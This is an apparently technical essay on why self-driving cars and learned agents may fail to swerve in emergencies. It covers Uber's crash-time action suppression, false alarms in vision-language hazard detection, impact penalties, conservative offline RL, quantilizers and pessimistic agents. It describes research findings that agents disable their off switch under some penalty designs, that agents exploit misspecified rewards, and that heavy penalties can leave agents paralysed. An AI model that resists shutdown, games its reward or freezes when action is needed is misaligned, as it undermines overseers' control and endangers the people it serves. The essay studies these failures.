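At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. The plan treated her as stationary, although she was also walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, the gap had closed.

The software registered an emergency only at that point. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. The software then held back any emergency response for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber meant the pause to give the software time to check the hazard and find another path, or to let the human operator take over. It told the investigators it added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

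The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. She had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show. After the pause, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. Braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from her when the pause began. Local police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had instantly braked that hard, it would have stopped in about 21 m, just short of her. Braking instantly at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. Removing the pause would therefore have helped little unless Uber had also relaxed this limit.

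A one-second pause with 1.2 seconds left clearly delays the response until it is useless. The pause is also hard to justify by the harm of a false alarm, because it suppressed straight-line braking, which is usually much less dangerous than a needless swerve.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with Uber's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car began emergency braking 1.4 seconds before the expected impact and avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the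 sensors worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

### Emergencies that aren't there

Uber was right to worry about false alarms, even though its remedy was bad. The US investigation into needless braking by Teslas covered 695,000 vehicles, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). About 3.7% of them, or 25,900, had reports of the problem. This doesn't show how often an alarm is false, because nobody has published how often the same cars braked for something real.

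False alarms are much more common in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Some developers use these models to interpret driving scenes. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested whether they can warn of danger while watching a video. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a false alarm on 97% of the 105 road clips that contained no risk, GPT-5.4 on 51% and Gemini 3 Flash on 33%. Newer models have since replaced all three. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), nearly all the models tested reported risks in more than half of the household scenes where the researchers had not placed a hazard.

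*Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested 17 older models on pairs of similar pictures, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a training session with a dummy. The models recognised 70–100% of the emergencies but also classified 31–96% of the safe scenes as dangerous. Even the model with the fewest false alarms flagged 80% of the emergencies and 31% of the safe scenes, so its warning should multiply the odds of danger by only about 2.6. An alarm from the detector in the example above multiplies the odds by 99, and the chance of real danger after one alarm was still only 9%. The pictures were deliberately confusing, so the models might do better on an ordinary road.

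When the researchers told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk, those models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies.

Some models may already have better evidence about whether a scene is dangerous than their answers suggest. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, showed two models pictures of a construction worker close to an excavator or well clear of it. One model wrongly called 74% of the distant scenes hazardous, and the other called all of them hazardous. Yet Zhou could distinguish near scenes from distant ones using the models' internal activity, and both models usually gave the nearby worker a higher hazard score.

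Zhou describes the score as roughly b + Δr, where r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if not. The model reports a hazard when the score is above zero. Moving the worker closer adds Δ, but if b is positive, the model reports a hazard wherever the worker stands. The presence of a worker affected the scores 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as distance did. When Zhou made one model's decision depend more directly on its internal record of distance, it correctly cleared 58% of the safe scenes instead of 36% and detected the same share of real hazards. For a car, this suggests checking a verbal warning against measured distances and speeds before acting on it.

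A correct warning may still be too vague to guide a maneuver. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 500 road scenes in Bangladesh. The models were right about whether a hazard was present 88.0–89.2% of the time, but answering "hazard" every time would have scored 89.0%. They correctly judged whether the risk was immediate or might develop later in at most 12.4% of the scenes. That judgment is difficult from a single picture, and the correct answers partly reflect the labellers' opinions. But a car needs it to choose between easing off the accelerator and swerving.

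A robot could also register that something unusual is happening and still move towards the danger. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three robot-control models on videos in which a hazard develops into visible harm. As the harm approached, activity changed in the parts of the models that process images and language, although much of this came from ordinary visual changes in the scene. In most of the tests, the models' first movement was towards the danger, possibly because developers train such models mainly to reach for and handle objects.

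## Penalties for large effects on the world

A car that has correctly judged the danger may still fail to swerve, because the reward it was trained on can penalize any action with large effects. Researchers proposed such penalties, called impact penalties, for agents whose designers cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room as fast as possible with a vase in its way. If the designer rewards only speed, the agent will walk into the vase. A ban on irreversible changes would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A penalty still allows the omelette if the reward for it is large enough.

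Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and b is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between them, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With λ = 0, the agent ignores its side effects.

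### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. Now suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

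To prevent this, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue, but it also has no reason to undo its own harmful changes. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The open door then becomes the baseline, so closing it counts as a new deviation, even if leaving it open lets in burglars.

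Some effects of an action appear only later. To catch them, the computer can simulate what happens after the action and what happens if it does nothing, then compare the two. These simulations are called rollouts.

### Two deviation measures

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures the options that an action removes. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps, and 0 if there is no route. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

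d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Breaking a vase makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives both the same penalty.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. Let V_g(s) be the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued goal g. Averaged over a set G of goals, the penalty is:

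d(s, b) = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(b) − V_g(s)|

The goals can be random, because a robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes worse at any task that involves the machine, and those tasks may well include what its designers really wanted. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

AUP penalizes absolute change, so it penalizes an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this so that the penalty would cover disabling the off switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch increases the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

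### When doing nothing means crashing

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Going back to the start of the episode may not help, because the computer may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues note a further problem on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the car receives no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats.

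It is also unclear what doing nothing means. A car could hold its steering wheel still, centre it or cut the power, and on a bend each would take the car to a different place. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. The formula therefore applies in the same way even when the baseline is a disaster.

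Take the truck 18 m ahead again. Suppose that the agent's average ability to pursue other goals would be 0 after doing nothing, because the car would be a wreck, 0.3 after braking and 0.8 after a successful swerve. Suppose also that this ranking is the same for every goal. Before multiplication by λ, the penalties are:

| | Do nothing | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
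| Losses only, from doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute change from braking | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Losses only, from braking | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the successful swerve gets the largest penalty and the crash gets none. The formula penalizes avoiding the truck as it would disabling an off switch, because in both cases the agent keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. If the truck were only a shadow, doing nothing might leave an ability of 0.9, and the same swerve, now pointless, would get a penalty of just 0.1, one eighth of the penalty it gets when it is necessary.

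The starting-state baseline does better here. If the agent's ability was 0.9 at the start of the trip, the penalty is 0.9 for the crash, 0.6 for braking and 0.1 for the swerve. But this baseline made the agent take away the customer's sushi.

Turner and colleagues' original formula makes the problem worse. It divides the total change by the agent's total ability after doing nothing, so that the scale of the goals doesn't matter. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, presents the same ratio. If doing nothing leaves no ability at all, the ratio is undefined. If it leaves an ability of 0.05, the penalty for the necessary swerve is 0.75/0.05, or 15, compared with 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for the swerve around a shadow. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the necessary swerve would lose the agent about 10 points, while completing the task earns 1. Turner and colleagues also allow dividing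 by the penalty for some mild action, which would avoid this problem.

Rollouts can also be misleading if, as in Turner and colleagues' method, they simulate one action followed by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent could then jump but not plan its landing. For a car, even an ordinary lane change would look like a crash, because the simulated car starts moving sideways and never straightens out. They suggest letting the agent's current policy choose the later actions in the simulation.

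Lindner and colleagues also distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which are useful for many tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing an onboard weapon. A heavy penalty on typical actions stops the agent from doing its job, while a heavy penalty on atypical ones interferes less with normal operation. A heavy penalty is reasonable for firing weapons, but a violent swerve is also atypical. A car could drive normally for years under a penalty that rules out swerving, and its designers might not discover the problem until the car needed to swerve to avoid a truck.

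### Choosing λ

Suppose the task reward is 0 for doing nothing, 0.5 for braking and 1 for the swerve. With absolute change from doing nothing, the total rewards are:

- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Brake:** 0.5 − 0.3λ
- **Swerve:** 1 − 0.8λ

The agent swerves if λ is below 1, brakes if λ is between 1 and about 1.67, and does nothing if λ is higher. A designer who raised λ to make the car more cautious would first cause a collision at 25 km/h, then one at full speed.

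An explicit penalty for crashing helps. If the task reward also subtracts 10 for the full-speed crash and 4 for the slower one, the agent swerves at any λ below 9. But designers use impact penalties mainly for harms they haven't thought to include in the task reward.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that designers usually choose λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a single step could take the agent from paralysis to unsafe behaviour. If a car's designers tune λ on ordinary driving, they may stop lowering it once the car changes lanes normally, when λ is still too high to allow an emergency swerve.

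*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that automatically raises the penalty weight λ after failures and lowers it after safe actions. Its guarantee requires that enough caution eventually prevents harm. If the cautious action is to do nothing in front of a truck, each crash would raise λ and make the agent more likely to do nothing the next time.

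Paralysis also occurs when engineers train real robots. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot could learn to stand still because this kept several of its penalties low. The researchers started training with no penalties and gradually raised them to full strength, so the robot learned to walk first. This method is harder to apply to swerving, because a robot earns rewards for walking all the time but for swerving only in a rare emergency.

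Another option is to do without λ and put the task first. The robots in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) look for policies that perform the task almost as well as possible, then choose the one with the fewest side effects. If avoiding a crash is part of the task, a side-effect penalty can't easily outweigh it.

### Changing the baseline or counting only losses

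Lindner and colleagues suggest a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, but they consider designing one for continuous control an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. In front of the truck, the obvious baseline is braking, which is also the usual minimal risk maneuver.

With braking as the baseline, doing nothing has a penalty of 0.3, so a high λ no longer makes the agent drive into the truck at full speed. But under absolute change, the swerve's penalty is 0.5 higher than braking's with either baseline, so the agent still stops choosing the swerve once λ exceeds 1. Braking isn't safe either, because the car still hits the truck.

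A penalty that counts only losses does not penalise a successful swerve. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this approach, penalising an action only if its effects are worse than those of doing nothing. However, when doing nothing leaves an ability of 0, no action can be worse, so even a swerve that wrecks the car receives no penalty.

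Combining the two changes works best in this example. When the penalty counts only losses relative to braking, it is 0 for the successful swerve and 0.3 for doing nothing. A failed swerve that leaves an ability of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.2, so a swerve that fails 30% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.06. This resembles the decision rule from the first part, which compares the maneuver with the best conventional action. The penalty does not reward improvements, though, so the task reward still has to give the agent a reason to swerve.

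Counting only losses also brings back the off-switch problem. When Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with the inaction baseline, the agents disabled the switch under the losses-only versions of both measures but not under the absolute versions. For a car, it seems better to put the off switch beyond the policy's control than to penalize the policy for avoiding crashes.

A deeper problem is that AUP measures what the agent can still do, so the penalty could be larger for wrecking the car than for killing a pedestrian. A wrecked car can pursue almost no goals, while a car that has killed a pedestrian may still be able to pursue most of them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of human values.

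### Experiments with impact penalties

Most of the evidence comes from gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties in the sushi and vase scenes and in a third where the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well in all three with the stepwise baseline. But the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing and chose the best λ for each penalty and scene, and a car in traffic would have neither advantage.

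Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds where the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. AUP succeeded in all five. A variant that counted only losses failed the off-switch test, and a version whose baseline was inaction from the start failed the vase test.

Another of the five tests measured whether an agent meddles in other people's activities. A pallet was moving towards a person, and the agent was supposed to leave it alone. But an emergency maneuver also interrupts something already under way, so good results on this test don't show that an agent would act when it should.

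*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended AUP beyond these toy scenes, using a single random goal. In 2021 Krakovna described SafeLife, a grid-based game with patterns that grow and change, as the most complex test of impact measures she knew of. She said basic tests in more realistic environments were still missing.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested their method on two real TurtleBots, small wheeled robots that made deliveries indoors, and they report that it reduced side effects. However, the penalty came from a central monitor that already had a definition of side effects, so this was not a test of relative reachability or AUP. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of either measure on a car, a drone or any other physical machine for which doing nothing is dangerous.

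### Penalties on energy and force

Energy and force are easier to define than the ability to pursue other goals, but the penalty's effect depends on which energy it counts. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 72 km/h has 300 kJ of kinetic energy. Swerving at constant speed keeps all of it, while braking to 25 km/h leaves 36 kJ. A penalty on the car's own kinetic energy therefore favours braking, even though the car then hits the truck.

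A penalty on the energy of the collision is better. If we treat the truck as immovable, the penalty is 300 kJ for doing nothing, 36 kJ for braking and zero for a successful swerve. If a failed swerve hits the truck at full speed, swerving has a lower expected penalty than braking when fewer than 12% of swerves fail. Arab and colleagues use a related measure, the speed at impact, to compare maneuvers.

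Collision energy is still a poor measure of harm to people. If the car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 72 km/h, the collision absorbs at most about 13 kJ, because the pedestrian is so much lighter than the car. That is less than the 36 kJ from hitting the truck at 25 km/h, so a penalty on energy alone would favour hitting the pedestrian.

Penalties on power, the rate at which motors add or remove energy, can also discourage useful actions. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) explains that penalising absolute power would discourage a walking robot from absorbing energy to steady itself as much as from adding energy. The researchers penalise only the energy that the motors add. In a car, a penalty on absolute power would discourage hard braking as well as hard acceleration.

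Force penalties have worked on real robots in an emergency where doing nothing is dangerous. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to protect itself during a fall. A detector hands control to a separate policy when a fall looks unavoidable. In simulation, it gave about 0.4 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls. At 50 checks per second, that could mean a false alarm every half-minute if errors were independent, but the researchers saw none when they pushed the real robot.

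The researchers penalize the falling policy for contact force above the weight of the body part that hits the ground. They multiply this force by 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, by 1 for the shins and shoulders, and by 0.5 for sturdier parts such as the torso and elbows. The robot learned to land on its sturdier parts, sometimes using movements impossible for a person, such as turning its waist by 180 degrees. Separate penalties discourage abrupt motion, but they didn't prevent these unusual movements.

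In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy reduced the average peak contact force by 68.3% compared with letting the walking controller continue, and by 59% compared with switching the joints to passive damping. On a real robot, it reduced the peak impulse (force multiplied by time) by 22.1% compared with damping. Impulse also fell by only 18% in the simulations, although the researchers measured it over a different length of time, so the real result is better than a comparison with the 59% reduction in force suggests. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs and ledges, where falls often do the most damage.

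In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy to prevent falls, soften those it can't prevent and stand up again. They report lower impact forces and successful tests on a real humanoid.

Both systems address the harm from the impact, so a strange movement can be worthwhile if it softens the landing. A car could use a similar penalty based on whom it hits and how hard. But Meng and colleagues set their weights by the cost and importance of the robot's own parts, and a car would need to give people the greatest weight.

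## Policies trained to prefer familiar actions

An impact penalty discourages a swerve because swerving has large effects. A car can also learn to avoid swerving because its training data contain few swerves. This happens in offline reinforcement learning, where a computer learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. This method avoids the danger of a half-trained car experimenting in traffic, but the computer has little basis for judging actions that the recordings don't show. The usual remedy is to assume that those actions are bad.

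### Why unseen actions look too good

The computer estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it expects from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. It trains each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The action a′ is the one the policy would take in s′. It doesn't come from the recordings, so it may be something no driver did there, and the network then has to estimate its value without a recorded example.

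The policy picks whichever action has the highest estimate, so the errors in these guesses don't average out. Suppose that in some ordinary scene braking is worth −5, and the network estimates this accurately because the recordings contain plenty of braking. Suppose also that the recordings contain no examples of 20 sharp steering angles, each really worth −50. If the network's errors on these 20 are independent, with a standard deviation of 30, the largest error will average about +56. A pointless swerve then appears to be worth about +6, and the policy prefers it to braking.

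The +6 also enters the target for the previous state, so the error spreads to earlier states. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such errors accumulate and pull a policy towards actions with falsely high values. A car that could practise would try the swerve, get −50 and correct its estimate.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots from recorded data without any safeguard against unseen actions, and the estimated values diverged early in training. Pessimism about unseen actions therefore guards against recklessness, and a car trained without it might swerve for no reason.

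### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training objective. The computer looks for the Q that minimizes:

α(E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

- **E_μ[Q(s, a)]** is the average value, over recorded states, of the actions that the current policy favours. Minimizing it pushes those values down.
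- **E_β[Q(s, a)]** is the average value of the actions that the recorded drivers took. The minus sign means that training pushes these values up.
- **E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²]** is the average squared gap between the estimates and their targets in the recordings. It keeps the values of familiar actions close to the evidence.
- **α** sets the strength of the pessimism.

The first two terms cancel where the policy does what the recorded drivers did. Without the second term, the estimates tend to be much too low, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

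If the computer stored a separate value for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero would give:

Q(s, a) = target − α(μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

The deduction depends on how much more often the policy takes an action than the recorded drivers did, not on whether the action is good.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy under their method maximizes reward in the recorded data minus a penalty, weighted by α, for departing from the recorded behaviour. In the truck example, braking has a loss of 100 and the tested swerve has a loss of 30. If recorded drivers in this position swerved once in 10,000 cases, the best policy for this single decision would swerve 0.36% of the time with α = 1 and 35% of the time with α = 0.01. It would swerve every time only if α were below about 0.0035. A designer could choose a value that low, but the policy would then also choose a useless swerve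 that looked 70 better than braking because of a network error.

The proportions are for a given state, so recordings of similar emergencies could keep the deduction small. If the recordings held many drivers facing trucks and a third of them swerved, the deduction for always swerving would be only 2α.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with α large enough, the policy's estimated value won't exceed its true value. The proof assumes that every action appears at least occasionally in each recorded state. For an action that never appears, the deduction above has no finite value. In a real network, how far the estimate falls depends on similar actions and on how long training runs. In their analysis, uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so an action recorded once is 100 times as uncertain as one recorded 10,000 times.

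Conservative Q-learning works well on ordinary tasks. In one test, it learned from recordings of a simulated walking robot, some made with an expert controller and some with a random one. It scored 91.1 on a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. A standard method without the penalty scored 0.8, and plain imitation scored 0.7. None of the benchmarks was designed to test an emergency in which the familiar actions fail.

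### Staying within the data

Another approach restricts the policy to actions that the recordings contain, known as the support of the data. The method of Mao and colleagues has this effect. When each action has a predictable result, their added training term favours a policy of the form:

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · exp(kV(s′))

V(s′) is the value of the state the action leads to, and k sets how strongly the policy prefers good outcomes.

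This treats rare and absent actions very differently. If drivers swerved once in 10,000 cases and swerving is worth 70 more than braking, the policy swerves half the time when k is about 0.13. If no driver ever swerved, β is zero, so the policy never swerves, whatever the value of k. Adding a few test-track swerves to the recordings could therefore change the policy's behaviour a great deal, provided the computer treats the test-track states as similar to those in real emergencies.

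*Beyond Penalization* (2026) presents DOSER, a newer method that first checks whether an action resembles the recorded ones. If it does, DOSER learns the action's value from recorded behaviour only. If it doesn't, DOSER lowers the action's value when it predicts harm and adds a bonus when it predicts a benefit. This is closer to what an emergency requires than a blanket penalty on unfamiliar actions. But DOSER would have to predict the benefit of an emergency swerve without similar examples in the data, so it could repeat the error that pessimism was meant to fix.

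### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from trusted behaviour, even if the agent's estimates are badly wrong. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it for agents whose stated goal leaves out something people care about.

The agent starts with a probability distribution D over actions, such as those careful human drivers would take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 the agent purely imitates D, and as q approaches zero it takes the best action that D contains.

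Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the central property:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of actions picks action a with probability Q(a), which is at most 1/q times the action's probability under the original distribution. If each action has some hidden harm, the expected hidden harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of choosing from the top 10% of actions, which causes at most ten times as much expected harm as following the original distribution.

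The same bound applies to actions that save lives. Suppose the truck is real, swerving has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and every other action the agent might pick is full braking:

| q | Largest possible increase in an action's probability | Chance of swerving | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.01% | 99.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1% | 99.3 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 10% | 93 |
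| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 100% | 30 |

With q = 0.01, the agent hits the truck at least 99% of the time even though it correctly ranks the swerve first. With q = 0.0001, it always swerves, but a disastrous action that it wrongly ranks first could also become 10,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very low utility, and this emergency fits that description.

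The choice of D matters more than the choice of q. In the Leeds simulator, at least 3 of the 22 drivers who met an oncoming car on the medium path steered towards the centre without braking. If D described drivers in that situation, q = 0.13 would be small enough for the agent to do the same every time, and no action could become more than about eight times as likely as it is under D. A designer who pooled many milder situations would get something closer to the figure of 1 in 10,000.

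Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a car quantilizes ten successive decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Sampling a whole maneuver at once avoids this compounding within the maneuver, but not across several maneuvers.

Carey tested the idea in three simulated games with a misleading reward. One game rewarded leaning forward, and an ordinary learner leaned until it fell over instead of hopping along. Quantilizers beat ordinary learners in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

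Carey's analysis also shows that the guarantee is useful when the stated reward may overrate an action without limit but can underrate it only by a bounded amount. If the reward can instead underrate an action badly but has a limit on how much it overrates one, either imitation or plain optimization offers a better guarantee. A reward with a heavy impact penalty can badly underrate a necessary swerve, so adding a quantilizer would be a poor way to make a car trained on that reward safer.

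### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized, pessimistic agent. The agent keeps many possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates from experience. Starting with the most probable, it selects models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β (not the β used above). It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

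Suppose braking is worth 0.2 under every model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has three models of the swerve:

| Model | Probability | Value of swerving |
|---|---|---|
| The tyres grip and the car gets past | 80% | 0.9 |
| The car slides wide and hits a barrier | 15% | 0.1 |
| The car rolls over | 5% | 0 |

Swerving has an average value of 0.735, far higher than braking. With β = 0.75, the agent considers only the first model and swerves. With β = 0.9, it also considers the second model, under which swerving is worth less than braking, so it brakes.

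Cohen and Hutter prove that, as the pessimism parameter β approaches 1, the agent becomes very unlikely to cause any event that has never happened before, within a broad class of events. Nobody has to specify in advance which events are bad. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs, then gives zero reward forever. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering that model, so any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

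If a car has never crashed or swerved violently, hitting the truck and swerving around it are both unprecedented. If every available action leads to one or the other, all the actions can have a worst-case value of zero. The agent then hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or another policy already known to be safe. The theorem still holds because it allows the mentor to cause new events.

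The agent also defers when it estimates that the mentor could do much better. Over time it performs at least as well as the mentor and defers less often. However, these results apply to the long run, and computing the agent's choices is impractical except with very simple models.

### Asking for help with a second left

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that learns when to ask for help so that it can avoid irreparable mistakes throughout its life. They multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

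They first prove that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, then the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero over time.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. It explains why an agent needs help with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and that could leave it with low reward forever. The paper's agent therefore asks a mentor for help when the mentor has never chosen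 the agent's proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation.

Both papers mention a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. But in their models the mentor answers before the agent acts, and nothing else changes while the agent waits. The truck 18 m ahead is only 0.9 seconds away. The drivers in the 1991 simulator experiment, who were already watching the road, took about a second to react, so a mentor who took that long would answer after the crash.

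Even with two seconds left, waiting for a mentor would leave the car only one, and in simulations by Arab and colleagues, steering was sure to work only with more than 1.3 seconds left. While it waits, the car must either brake, which uses up grip and distance, or carry on, which is the worst option. A human mentor may also not be watching, as happened in Tempe.

A fast computer could serve as the mentor, which would remove most of the delay, but it would then have to determine when to swerve.

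Asking experts in advance is more promising. Engineers could show them thousands of simulated emergencies and store their answers, but the agent would have difficulty deciding which answer applies. Plaut and colleagues assume that when an agent copies the expert's action from a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Near the limits of grip and space, L would have to be very large, because half a metre of road can separate an escape from a crash. The agent would then need many stored answers near those limits.

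When there is time, asking for help is sensible. A robotaxi at a dark traffic signal can wait for remote staff, although the San Francisco power failure showed that this causes problems when many cars do it at once.

### When every familiar action is bad

Pessimism about an unfamiliar action is reasonable if a familiar one is good enough. In front of the truck, braking and carrying on may both be inadequate. The agent's choice then depends on whether it is pessimistic about outcomes or merely penalizes rare actions.

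Suppose the worst possible crash has a loss of 100. Braking would lead to a loss of 90 to 100, and the swerve, which the agent knows little about, would lead to a loss of 20 to 100. An agent that compares worst cases finds a tie at 100. It can break the tie by comparing average losses, which are 95 for braking and 60 for swerving if all values in each range are equally likely, so it swerves. An agent that adds a rarity penalty of 50 to the swerve's average brakes instead, because the swerve's score rises to 110, which is higher than the loss from the worst possible crash.

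If the harm from braking would be only 0 to 10, both agents correctly brake. They act differently only when the familiar action is nearly as bad as anything that could happen. The worst outcome of a swerve can also be worse than the crash it avoids, for example if the car ends up on a crowded pavement. An agent that is pessimistic about outcomes would then have a good reason to brake.

Even braking may be less familiar than it seems. Recorded drivers braked thousands of times, but perhaps never at 72 km/h with a truck 18 m ahead. Conservative Q-learning applies its penalty only in recorded states. In front of the truck, the network has to extrapolate from milder scenes, in which braking worked and hardly anyone swerved. It may therefore give braking a high value that reflects those scenes rather than this one. To be consistent, a designer should be as uncertain about braking here as about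 swerving.

None of this justifies swerving by default. For the untested swerve in the earlier example, braking is better unless the danger is at least 80% likely. A rarity penalty that makes the car brake in that case is correct, but the same penalty is a mistake when engineers have tested the swerve thoroughly and ordinary drivers seldom need it. A penalty based only on driving logs can't distinguish an untested swerve from a well-tested but rare one, so the designer would have to include the test results in the training data or use them to reduce the penalty.

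### Steering back to familiar states

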